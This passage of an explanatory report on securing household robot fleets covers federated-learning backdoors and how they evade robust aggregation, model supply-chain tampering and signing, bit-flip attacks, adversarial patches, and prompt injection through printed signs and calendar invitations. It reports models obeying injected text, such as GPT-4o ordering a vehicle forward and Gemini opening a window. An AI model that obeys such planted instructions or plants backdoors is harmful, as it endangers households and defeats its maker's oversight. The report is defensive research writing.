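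In this attack, called model replacement, the attacker first trains a version of the full model that does the normal task well and contains the backdoor. The attacker then multiplies its difference from the current model by n/η, which is 100 in the example, and submits the result. Changes from honest devices barely interfere because they mostly cancel out near the end of training.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Ten of the 100 participants were active in each round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. One attacker, active in one round, immediately raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%, and the model did its ordinary task as well as before. The backdoor then weakened, and the green-car version worked less well than the striped-wall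 version. The researchers suspect that green cars resembled the honest participants' pictures more closely, so honest training overwrote that backdoor sooner.

In a second task, predicting the next word, the attack needed only 8 of about 80,000 participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. Backdoors inserted in the early rounds of training soon disappeared, but those inserted near the end tended to last a long time. Participants who altered only their data and otherwise followed the rules had much less influence, because averaging diluted it. In the photograph task, an attacker using bad data needed 20% of the participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%.

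### Averages that resist extreme reports

The obvious defence is to give a report of 300 less weight. The table applies four such rules to the example. It also gives the accuracy without an attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues list for each rule, measured on a standard set of photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 devices.

| Rule | New value in the example | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
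| Plain average | 5.01 | 86.6% |
| Clipping at 0.05 | 2.01 | 86.6% |
| Median | 2.01 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.01 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 2.01 | 46.9% |

Clipping, also called norm-bounding, shrinks any change above a limit to that limit. In a real model, the server measures the length of the whole update across all weights and scales it down without changing its direction. In the example, a limit of 0.05 reduces the change of 300 to 0.05, and the new value is 2.0104, which is 0.0004 more than after an honest round. At that pace, an extra move of 3 would take 7,500 rounds, even if updates from the honest devices never counteracted it.

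Clipping works less well against several attackers at once. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined it with added noise, a backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round, though not for every trigger sentence. Limits low enough to stop the attack also made the model worse at its ordinary task. Clipping also shrinks legitimate changes from unusual homes. A robot in a house with a spiral staircase may have a change of 0.4 to report, and the server would keep an eighth of it.

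To take the median, the server sorts the reports for each weight and uses the middle one. A report of 300 then has no more effect than a report of 0.02, and an attacker must control about half the devices to set the result. But taking the median also discards honest reports that are in the minority. If 30 robots in homes with deep carpets report 0.2 and the other 70 report 0.01, the average is 0.067 but the median is 0.01. In the word-prediction task, switching to the median lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

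The trimmed mean discards the m largest and m smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where m is the server's estimate of the number of attackers. If m is 1 and two devices report 300, one of those reports stays in the average and the new value is about 5.07. If m is 30, the server discards the values from all the carpeted homes. The rule works well when the estimate is good. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), one attacker sent random noise alongside 11 honest devices. This completely disrupted the plain average, while the trimmed mean stayed near 80% accuracy and the median reached only about 60%.

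Krum picks one update and drops the rest. It picks the update with the smallest total distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is now the number of updates in the round and f is the assumed number of attackers. A change of 300 is never picked because it is far from every other update, but honest updates from very different homes are also far from each other. An attacker with several devices can therefore form the tightest group by sending nearly identical updates close to the current model. The server then installs the backdoor without averaging it with honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a round with 1,000 participants and found that Krum would very probably pick a malicious update even if attackers were a tiny fraction of the participants.

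Krum's accuracy is only 46.9% because a single device's update represents everybody's data poorly. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, brings accuracy back up to 86.2%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it similarly vulnerable, since an attacker can scale up an update and still keep it close enough to the others.

All these rules act on reports that stand out, so attackers try to blend in. One method, called "Little Is Enough", estimates the average and spread of the honest changes and moves only slightly away from the average. If honest changes average 0.01 and typically vary by 0.02, a report of 0.03 looks normal. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists this among several attacks that optimise an update to pass a common defence. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack that uses feedback from the server's averaging to adjust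 its disguise. Against nine robust rules on two data sets, it raised the success rate by an average of 47.07%.

Better statistical methods can't fully solve this problem. As Sen and Dasgupta explain, the server doesn't see the local data, so it has trouble telling an unusual but honest device from a manipulated one. Federated learning is most useful when homes differ, but those differences also make an attacker harder to detect.

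### How many devices an attacker could control

Some of the most alarming results assume that the attacker controls a quarter of all devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that for Gboard, which has about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones. They estimate that attackers could realistically control at most about 0.1% of devices if they only feed in bad data, and about 0.01% if they break into devices and rewrite the updates. In the robot fleet, those limits would be 100 and 10 robots.

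Their reasoning is mostly about the money and effort an attack would take. An attacker has to buy or infect the devices, stay undetected, and adapt the malware each time the maker updates its software. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Someone with enough inside access to control a tenth or more of all devices could probably control the server too, and wouldn't need to poison the model from outside. These limits also assume that the attacker can't register thousands of nonexistent robots.

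At these shares, the damage was often small. On the photographs, with plain averaging, bad data lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and rewritten updates lowered it to 82.9%. Rewritten updates did more harm on the other two data sets, cutting accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records and from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives the loss on the characters as only about two percentage points. With clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, the loss was at most one percentage point on all three data sets. Clipping takes little more computation than a plain average, and it protected about as well as the complicated rules. A cap on how much data each device may contribute also worked well against bad data.

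Most of the protection comes from random selection. If 10 of 100,000 robots are hostile and the server picks 50 at random for each round, about one round in 200 includes a hostile robot. In the other 199, only honest robots train the model, and their updates can undo the damage.

But Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors, for which one round in 200 may be enough. In the word-prediction task, a backdoor inserted in a single round remained effective for more than 20 rounds. The 8 attackers among 80,000 participants made up 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. So the two sets of results don't really conflict. A maker that selects robots at random and clips their updates has little reason to fear a general loss of accuracy, but it may still have reason to fear a backdoor, such as one that makes a robot drop things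 when it sees a logo.

Newer papers disagree on how practical the replacement attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic in practice than a slower attack that sends small backdoored updates over many rounds. If only one device takes part in the slow attack, the backdoor may fade as honest training continues.

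The attacker's share of the whole fleet can also understate their influence on what the model learns about rare objects. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) simulates participants who train a shared model on their own drawings. One person who mislabels a class of drawings should have little effect as long as others contribute honest drawings of the same class. But if a group mislabels most of the drawings in that class, the model should adopt the wrong label within a few rounds. Similarly, if only 20 of the 100,000 homes have a stairlift, an attacker with 30 robots and a fake stairlift would control 0.03% of the fleet but supply most of what the model learns about stairlifts.

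As a defence, the server can keep a small set of trusted examples and give less weight to updates that conflict with them, a method called FLTrust. *Federated Art Chase* predicts that this would suppress partial attacks, but not one in which every participant mislabels the same class. A manufacturer would also need trusted recordings of stairlifts in advance, and it is least likely to have recordings of rare objects.

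### Privacy also hides the attacker

The server normally needs access to each robot's update to apply the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. It also needs access for clipping, unless it relies on the robots to clip their own updates, which a hostile robot won't do. Households have good reason to object to this access. Wingarz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct training data from updates, in some cases pixel by pixel, so an update could reveal what a bedroom looks like even if the pictures of it never left the robot.

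Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the total to the server. In a simple version, two robots agree on a random number, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts. If both have a change of 0.01 and the number is 7, the server receives 7.01 and −6.99. Neither figure reveals anything about a home, but they add up to 0.02, the correct total. Real systems do this for every weight across many devices.

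In the example with 100 devices, the server would receive only the total of the changes, 300.99. That total looks wrong, but the server can't identify which device caused it, and a smaller, better-aimed change might not look wrong. The server also can't calculate a median from a total. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called it a difficult open problem to build checks into secure aggregation without losing the privacy or making the process too slow.

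*Fast, Private, and Protected* later introduced a method that recovers from attacks without examining individual updates and selects devices partly by reputation. In tests, it ended with close to 80% accuracy, about as good as the trimmed mean. But the attackers in those tests sent noise or reversed their updates. Both attacks sharply reduce the combined model's accuracy, which the server can notice, whereas a backdoor causes no such drop.

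Devices can instead protect their data by adding random noise to their updates before sending them, a technique called local differential privacy. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested three such schemes and found that poisoned updates could destabilise training or sharply reduce accuracy, even with robust averaging. The noise may well help the attacker, because it makes honest updates look erratic too.

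How much a maker should mask the updates therefore depends on what it already collects. If it uploads video from the home, as Figure does, masking the updates adds little privacy, and the maker may as well inspect them. If the recordings stay on the robot, masking the updates does much to keep the recordings private, but the maker then has to look for backdoors in the combined model without knowing which robot to suspect or what the trigger looks like.

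## Tampering with models and updates on their way to the device

A model trained on clean data can still be altered before it reaches the robots. The maker's programs convert the model, sign it and copy it several times on its way from the training server to 100,000 kitchens. An attacker who can replace it during this process doesn't need to poison any training data. The table follows an over-the-air update, which is new software or a new model sent through the network.

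| Step | What happens | What an attacker could substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Training software produces the weights | A software library or the model the maker started from |
| Package | The maker shrinks the weights and adds settings files | The conversion program or a settings file |
| Sign | The secret key approves the package | The package, just before signing |
| Publish | The package goes to a download server | An older package with a valid signature |
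| Download | The robot fetches the package | The same, or a file too big for the robot's storage |
| Verify | The robot checks the signature | The robot's copy of the public key, or the time on its clock |
| Install | The robot writes the model to storage | The file, after the check |
| Load | The robot copies the weights into memory | Single bits of the weights |

An attack on the first two steps is especially useful because the altered model or update gets a genuine signature. In late 2022, somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, a public store of software libraries. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, used a package with the same name from its own store, but the standard installer preferred the public one. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that the fake package collected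 user names, network addresses and files from programmers' home directories and sent them out. This package only stole information, but the same method could have altered a model on a maker's training server before anyone signed it.

Packaging is risky because the maker often has to convert the trained model into a form the robot can run. The maker may, for example, store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which rounds the numbers. Smith and Ingram cite research on attacks that use this rounding as the trigger, so the model misbehaves only after conversion. A maker that tests the model only before conversion would miss such an attack.

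*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication. An insider could alter the model after training but before release, and a signature made only at release would cover the altered version.

### What a signature proves

The coalition treats a signature as a way to attach someone's name to a claim. The simplest claim is that a model has a certain fingerprint. A signer can also claim that the model was produced by a certain process from certain data, or that it reached a certain score on a test. Before checking the signature, the recipient has to decide whose claims to believe.

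If the signer lies or makes a mistake, the signature remains valid, but the recipient knows who made the false claim and can stop trusting that signer. Signing also removes the need to trust everyone who stores or forwards the file, because any change they make invalidates the signature. But the coalition says signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

A legitimate supplier can also send out a faulty update by mistake. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a file that helped its software recognise attacks. The file referred to a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike checked such files automatically, but a bug in the check let this one through. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

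CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing at every start and couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. A signature check couldn't have prevented this, because the file did come from CrowdStrike, but sending it to a few machines first would have helped.

The faulty file was data, not a new version of the program, and a model's weights are data too. A robot maker might therefore test a new model less thoroughly than new software, even though the model can change the robot's behaviour more than new software can.

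### Separate keys for separate jobs

If a maker signs its updates with a single key, a thief who steals the key can send anything to the whole fleet, and a maker that loses it can no longer update its robots. The Update Framework, a public specification for secure updates, addresses both problems by dividing the signing among several keys. Its development began in late 2009 and built on work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux computers.

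The specification has four main roles, each with its own key or keys. "Offline" here means that nobody can reach the key from the update server.

| Role | What it signs | Where to keep the keys | What a thief gains from this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all roles | Offline | The power to replace the other keys, and then to approve anything |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each approved file | Offline | Approval for a malicious file, but not the other signatures it needs |
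| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Offline if possible | Very little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the latest snapshot | Online, because an automatic process signs often | The ability to hide new releases |

When a robot looks for an update, it fetches any newer root files, then the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and the model. It checks that each file except the model has enough valid signatures and a version number no lower than the last one the robot accepted, and that the current files haven't expired. It then compares the model with the fingerprint in the targets list. It also stops downloading at the listed size, so an attacker can't fill its storage with an endless file.

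Suppose the robot runs model 41, which has a known security flaw, and the maker has just released model 42. An intruder on the download server offers the signed files for model 40, but the robot refuses them because their version numbers are too low. The intruder then tries a freeze attack, which means continuing to offer the files for model 41. Their signatures are valid and their version numbers are acceptable, so the robot appears to be up to date. But if the timestamp expires after a day, the robot detects the problem because the intruder can't sign a new one.

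Someone who controls the robot's connection can always block an update. The specification guarantees only that the robot will notice, so the maker has to decide what it does next. If the robot stops working when its files expire, an attacker can disable it by cutting off its internet connection. If it keeps working, it may run the vulnerable model for months. For a robot that carries kettles, a sensible compromise might be to allow only simple chores until it can check for updates again.

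The snapshot must give the version number of each targets list, and it seems worth including the list's fingerprint too, which the specification makes optional. Otherwise, somebody who has stolen the targets keys and can intercept a robot's traffic could send a malicious list with the expected version number, and the robot would accept it. Including the fingerprint means the thief also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys.

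### When two of three keys are needed and one is lost

Each role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures, called a threshold. Suppose the robot maker gives root keys to three engineers, Amara, Ben and Chloe, and requires two signatures. If Chloe loses her key, Amara and Ben can still provide both signatures, and anyone who finds the key can provide only one.

Amara and Ben can still sign, so signing continues. They create a new key for Chloe and write version 2 of the root file, which lists the new key in place of the lost one. A robot accepts version 2 only if it carries two signatures from keys listed in version 1 and two from keys listed in version 2. Amara's and Ben's keys are on both lists, so their signatures meet both conditions. A robot that has been in storage for a year and missed several such changes fetches each missed version in order and checks it against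 the one before.

A thief who finds the lost key can provide only one signature, since signing twice with it still counts as one. After a robot has accepted version 2, the key is useless against that robot. Until then, a thief who also stole Ben's key could deceive the robot, and an intruder on the download server could try to prolong this period by withholding version 2. The old root file's expiry date limits how long that can last. If Ben also lost his key before the change, Amara alone couldn't approve a new root file, and the maker would have to reach every robot by some other route.

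The numbers show why two of three is a good compromise. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and a 1% chance of being lost, all independently. With a single key, the maker faces a 1% risk of each. With two of three, the chance that thieves get enough keys is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%, and the chance of losing too many keys is the same. If all three signatures were necessary, theft would almost never succeed, but the chance of losing at least one key would be nearly 3%. These figures depend on independence, so a maker that keeps all three keys in one safe gets much less protection.

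Thresholds also do little to protect keys on a connected server, because an intruder there can use all of them at once. The deployment advice for Uptane, a version of the framework for vehicles, therefore accepts single keys for some automated roles. Its example thresholds are five signatures out of eight for the root role and three out of four for the main targets role. It advises a supplier that signs its own software to have at least two keys, so that there is a spare, but allows a threshold of one. This protects against losing a key but not against theft, because a thief can sign with either key. The advice recommends higher thresholds where a stolen key would affect more of the car's computers.

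### Two servers for a car

A car contains many small computers, often from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different updates. Uptane divides the job of updating them between two servers. The Image repository holds the approved software, and people sign its file lists with offline keys. The Director, an automated server, looks up a particular car in a database and signs instructions for what each of its computers should install. The car's main computer checks the information from both servers and refuses an update if the two don't match.

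An intruder who controls only the Director can't introduce new software but can order a car to install approved files that don't work together. To limit this, the Image repository's lists should include each file's release counter and compatible hardware. The car can then refuse an older release, or software meant for another kind of computer, even when the Director's order has a valid signature.

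An attack through a supplier is harder. Somebody who steals a brake supplier's key and takes over the Image repository may be able to publish malicious brake software there, but no car will install it unless the attacker also controls the Director, which tells cars what to install.

This protection is weaker for computers that are too slow or have too little memory to run all the checks. Uptane lets such a computer check only the Director's list of files. An attacker who has the key for that list and can send messages on the car's internal network could then install malicious software on the computer. The computer also has no secure way to cancel a stolen key over the air. A household robot may well have the same arrangement, with one capable processor and many small motor controllers that move its arms.

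The car also needs to know the correct time. An attacker can make expired files look current by setting its clock back, or make every valid file look expired by setting it forward. The advice is to avoid relying on GPS for the time, because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals.

Even with these checks, recovery from a stolen key can be slow. Uptane recommends that after a serious key theft the manufacturer have owners bring their vehicles to a dealer, because without trusted hardware it is difficult to be sure that a remote update reaches a compromised computer securely. At one hour per robot, servicing 100,000 robots in person would take one technician about 50 years of full-time work, and 500 technicians more than a month. In the meantime, many households would have no robot, or one they shouldn't trust.

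### Model files that run programs

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as mostly data with some code. The weights are only numbers, but the code is a problem if it is in the model file and runs as soon as somebody opens the file.

Python programmers often save models in a format called Pickle. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add instructions that run other commands. These commands run while the file is loading, before the model makes any predictions. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 more than 100 malicious models that exploited this weakness appeared on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Similar files were still appearing there a year later.

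Updating a device's software doesn't always protect it from malicious models. Keras, a library for building models, lets users add small pieces of their own Python code to a model, and an attacker can replace this code with malicious code. Versions after 2.12 have a safe mode that guards against this. According to Smith and Ingram, however, the library still loads models from older versions in the old way, so an attacker could compromise an up-to-date robot by saving a malicious model in the old format.

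A format called safetensors avoids the problem by storing the parameters so that a program can load them safely. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights. A maker needs to restrict file formats as well as check signatures, because a Pickle file with a valid signature can still be harmful. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a rule against Pickle files as an example of a policy that an organisation can apply alongside the signature check.

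### Signing a whole model

A model's files normally include its weights, its settings and, in a language model, a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. If the maker signs each file separately, an attacker can combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. Every signature would be valid, but the model could produce nonsense.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard format that solves this with one signature for the whole model. The signer lists every file with its fingerprint and signs the list. The recipient recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the signed list. The signature is in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't have to change.

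The format accepts many kinds of key, including certificates that signers issue to themselves. This makes it easy to adopt, but the recipient has to decide which keys to trust. An attacker can sign a malicious model with a new key, and software that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept it. The robot therefore also has to check that the signature comes from the maker.

Some large publishers already use the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025. The OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has worked with Google's Kaggle site on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing will probably reach far more people than a tool they have to run themselves. But it can't reveal changes made between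 training and upload, so the coalition wants the earlier signature too.

In July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised organisations to sign the models, settings and control logic on edge devices and to verify the signatures before loading. It also recommended encrypting models, where feasible, so that each copy works on only one device.

### Borrowed models and lists of ingredients

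A robot maker may download a base model that somebody else has trained and adapt it with recordings from homes, instead of training one from scratch. A valid signature on the base model doesn't rule out poisoned training data. Adapting the model with clean data may not remove a backdoor, since those that Hu and colleagues planted in language models survived such training.

The maker then signs the adapted model with its own key, and the robots check only that signature, which doesn't identify the base model. A bill of materials records this. For a model, it lists the base model, data sets and software that went into it, with their versions. The Canadian Centre recommends keeping one for software and, where possible, one for models, and updating both after every change.

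Such a list is most useful once somebody has found a problem. If a public base model turns out to contain a backdoor, for example, a maker with good records can quickly identify the affected releases and the robots that run them. Without records, its engineers may have to search old training folders or ask former colleagues. Thapa and colleagues include these lists among the defences against attacks through suppliers. The lists don't detect anything by themselves, however, so a poisoned data set looks like any other entry until somebody discovers the poisoning.

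### Changing a few bits

An attacker who can alter a model's stored weights doesn't have to replace the model. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and changing some bits alters the weight far more than changing others. In the usual 32-bit format, changing one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 170 trillion trillion trillion. In the 8-bit format that small devices often use, changing the first bit turns 3 into −125.

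In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published a method for finding the bits in a model's weights that do the most damage when flipped. It calculates how strongly each bit affects the model's errors, flips the worst one and repeats. They tried it on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up about 93 million bits. Flipping 13 of those bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same researchers later planted a backdoor in a similar model by flipping 84 of its 88 million bits. The model then put 92% of test images containing the trigger in the attacker's chosen category.

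These attacks assume that the attacker knows the weights and can change exact bits. The weights are easier to learn in a fleet, because an attacker who extracts them from one robot can work out which bits to flip in all the others. The difficulty of changing those bits undetected depends on where they are. Changing even one bit in a stored file alters its fingerprint, so a robot that checks the fingerprint again before loading will refuse the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking after download and, ideally, again just before loading. Checking a large model takes time, so a maker that wants its robot to start quickly may be tempted to check only after download.

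Once the weights are in memory, the signature no longer protects them. In 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto altered models' weights in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. Their program ran on the same card as the model and accessed parts of the memory so often that neighbouring bits flipped, an effect called Rowhammer. In the worst case, a single flipped bit cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The test used a workstation card, not a robot, and an attacker would first need to get a program running beside the model. Memory that corrects its own errors blocks the attack but is somewhat slower. Restarting the robot also helps, because it reloads the weights from the undamaged file, but an attacker whose program is still on the robot can flip the bits again.

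## Inputs that deceive every copy of the same model

A robot with a cleanly trained model, a valid signature and undamaged memory can still make a dangerous mistake if an attacker controls what it sees or hears. The attacker doesn't need an account, a signing key or a share of the training data, and a printed sheet of paper or a calendar invitation may be enough.

### Small changes that add up

Unlike a backdoor, an adversarial example works on a model that nobody has tampered with. It exploits what Wingarz and colleagues call "pockets" in which the model already misbehaves. Suppose the model f should give the image x the label y. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

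maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. If size means the largest change to any one pixel and ε is one brightness step out of 255, a person would see no difference between the two pictures.

A toy model shows how such a small change can matter. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and detects a cup if the total is above zero. For one picture of a cup, the total is 60. If an attacker changes every pixel's brightness by one step in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, to −40, and the model no longer detects the cup. Changing every pixel by one step in a random direction would typically change the total by only about 1. Real models are far more complicated,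 but they can also be sensitive to thousands of tiny changes that all push the result the same way.

An attacker who has extracted the weights from a robot can calculate which way to change each pixel to make the model's answers worse. Without the weights, the attacker can try random changes, see which ones make the answers worse and continue in that direction. This takes longer, but the attacker can do it at home.

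### Patterns that have to work on the street

An attacker usually can't edit the picture inside somebody else's robot, and has to put something in front of its camera instead. The robot then sees the object from changing distances and angles and in changing light, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. A pattern that works only in one exact picture is useless here, so attackers optimise its average effect over many conditions:

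maximise E[L(f(P(x, δ, t)), y)], subject to area(δ) ≤ ρ

P pastes the pattern δ into the scene x, t is a random choice of position, angle and lighting, and E is the average over scenes and values of t. ρ limits the pattern's area. The pattern no longer has to be invisible, because people ignore many strange posters. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses this kind of objective to find a single patch that misleads robot-control models across viewpoints and scenes.

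In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers varied the brightness, contrast, scale and sharpness of their patches while designing them, then used a phone screen to show them to a physical test vehicle. The vehicle drove almost straight without the patches, but with them it steered as the researchers intended and completed the whole planned sequence in both test environments.

Cars on sale have been harder to fool. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system, but a result from one car is weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks, meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs, on four recent car models from major brands. They built each attack against two public AI models, which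 gave 30 combinations of attack, AI model, car and sign, and drove past each altered sign three times.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, both on the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks tested on models other than the ones they were built for. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, so they don't cover every condition, but they were much broader than earlier tests on commercial cars.

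One likely reason for the low rate is that many cars store the signs they detect. The team showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign is more likely to work on such a car, because the car has to detect it only once. If the chance of that is 10% at each of the ten moments, the attack succeeds 65% of the time.

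When the team recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from the reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that the attacks succeeded against had it, and the one car without it resisted them all.

A model's mistake doesn't always make the vehicle behave wrongly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused over 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans ahead. It also cites a case in which patches on a road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react. A high error rate in a model is therefore a reason to test the whole vehicle, but it doesn't by itself show that the vehicle will crash.

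### Signs that a model follows as orders

Many newer robots use models that process pictures and language together. These models can follow spoken requests and read labels, but they can also mistake the text on a label for a request. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two types of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker changes the task instruction, for example by breaking into the job queue. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the owner's instruction unchanged and places text where the robot will read it, such as on a notice or an appliance.

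Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested the indirect route on a small robotic vehicle with a camera. They placed a second vehicle in its path, so that the right decision was to stop, and added a printed sign telling it to proceed. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, and counted how often each model ordered the vehicle to drive on.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
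|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the vehicle in the way | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The team scored the models' answers to photographs from the vehicle's camera, so these figures measure wrong commands rather than collisions. Both models are well behind today's best, but there is no strong reason to expect better models to be safer by default. GPT-4o was better at reading than the other model, and the researchers suspect that this is why their signs worked better on it. In one case, it wrote that moving forward could cause a crash, then concluded from the sign that doing so was safe.

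A written order on a cardboard sign doesn't always fool a model. In an example with pedestrians on a crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" failed, but the same word in different colours succeeded. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched for the best wording and appearance together. In a simulated task where a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing, the best wording in black and white fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours too raised this to 72.75%. The signs worked almost as well on pictures not used in the search. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also fooled the driving model, so bystanders may not understand the instruction on a sign.

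The researchers also let a simulated drone fly the whole landing. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign marking it as safe to land on, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

### A calendar invitation that opens a window

An attacker's text can also reach a home through the owner's messages. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini models, which can read a user's email and calendar and control household appliances. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided the victim's settings let a calendar invitation through.

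The attacker put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, the part of the assistant that handles the calendar fetched the titles and passed them to a central model, which plans what the assistant does. Google had tried to stop one part of the assistant from starting another, so the calendar part couldn't operate the windows in the victim's home. But the attacker's text was now in the central model's context, and it included an instruction to wait for an ordinary word such as "thanks". When the victim thanked the assistant, the central model called the part that controls the home.

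The researchers used this method to open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on lights. They demonstrated 14 scenarios, including one in which the victim's phone joined a video call and showed the attacker video from its camera. They used their own accounts. The demonstrations show that these attacks were possible, but they did not measure how often the attacks would have worked on the public.

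Azdoufal had to reach Eiliko's servers to rewrite the toy's memory, but here the assistant itself fetched the attacker's text while handling a normal request. Nassi and colleagues say audio could also carry such attacks, although they used text in their own. A robot that treats all speech as instructions could presumably follow commands from a television or a visitor at the door.

The team reported the flaws to Google on 22 February 2025. Before the study came out, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google described the techniques as "theoretical" in its statement, although a video shows the attack opening the window.

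### Copies, relatives and strangers

Two robots with the same weights, software and settings apply the same calculation to an input, so they will normally give the same answer to identical pictures. (Some language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary.) In practice, two cameras will never record quite the same picture, but a pattern designed to work across many angles and lighting conditions already allows for such differences. If it deceives one robot, that is strong evidence that it will deceive the rest of a fleet of 100,000.

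The input still has to reach each copy of the model. A poster in one street affects only the machines that pass it, whereas invitations can go to thousands of people with almost no extra effort. A sticker on a popular brand of cereal would be somewhere in between.

An attack transfers when it is built for one model but also works on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three research models in a driving simulator, with patches placed on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway. The patches kept 73% to 91% of their effect on models they weren't designed for. At a transfer rate of 80%, for example, a patch that fools its intended model 90 times in 100 fools the other model 72 times. The transferred patches also steered the models'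 output in 65% to 79% of video frames during the critical period, so a system that waits for a brief error to pass might wait too long.

Other results show much weaker transfer between models. *UniAda* (2026) compares three ways of attacking driving models and finds that all of them transfer weakly, probably because the attacks fit one model's internal structure too closely. The commercial cars also resisted most attacks that researchers had built on public models.

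Shared ancestry explains at least some of this difference. Fernandez and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between models with related image encoders, the parts that turn pictures into numbers. Wang, Li and Xu (2026) note in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* that an attacker can build a patch on a public robot model and use it against private models adapted from it. In simulations, they designed patches using one group of tasks and tried them on three more. Under each of seven attacks, the robot model OpenVLA completed at most 10% of the tasks in any group. Competing robots built from the same public model may therefore share a weakness even if their makers share no data.

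### One model or four

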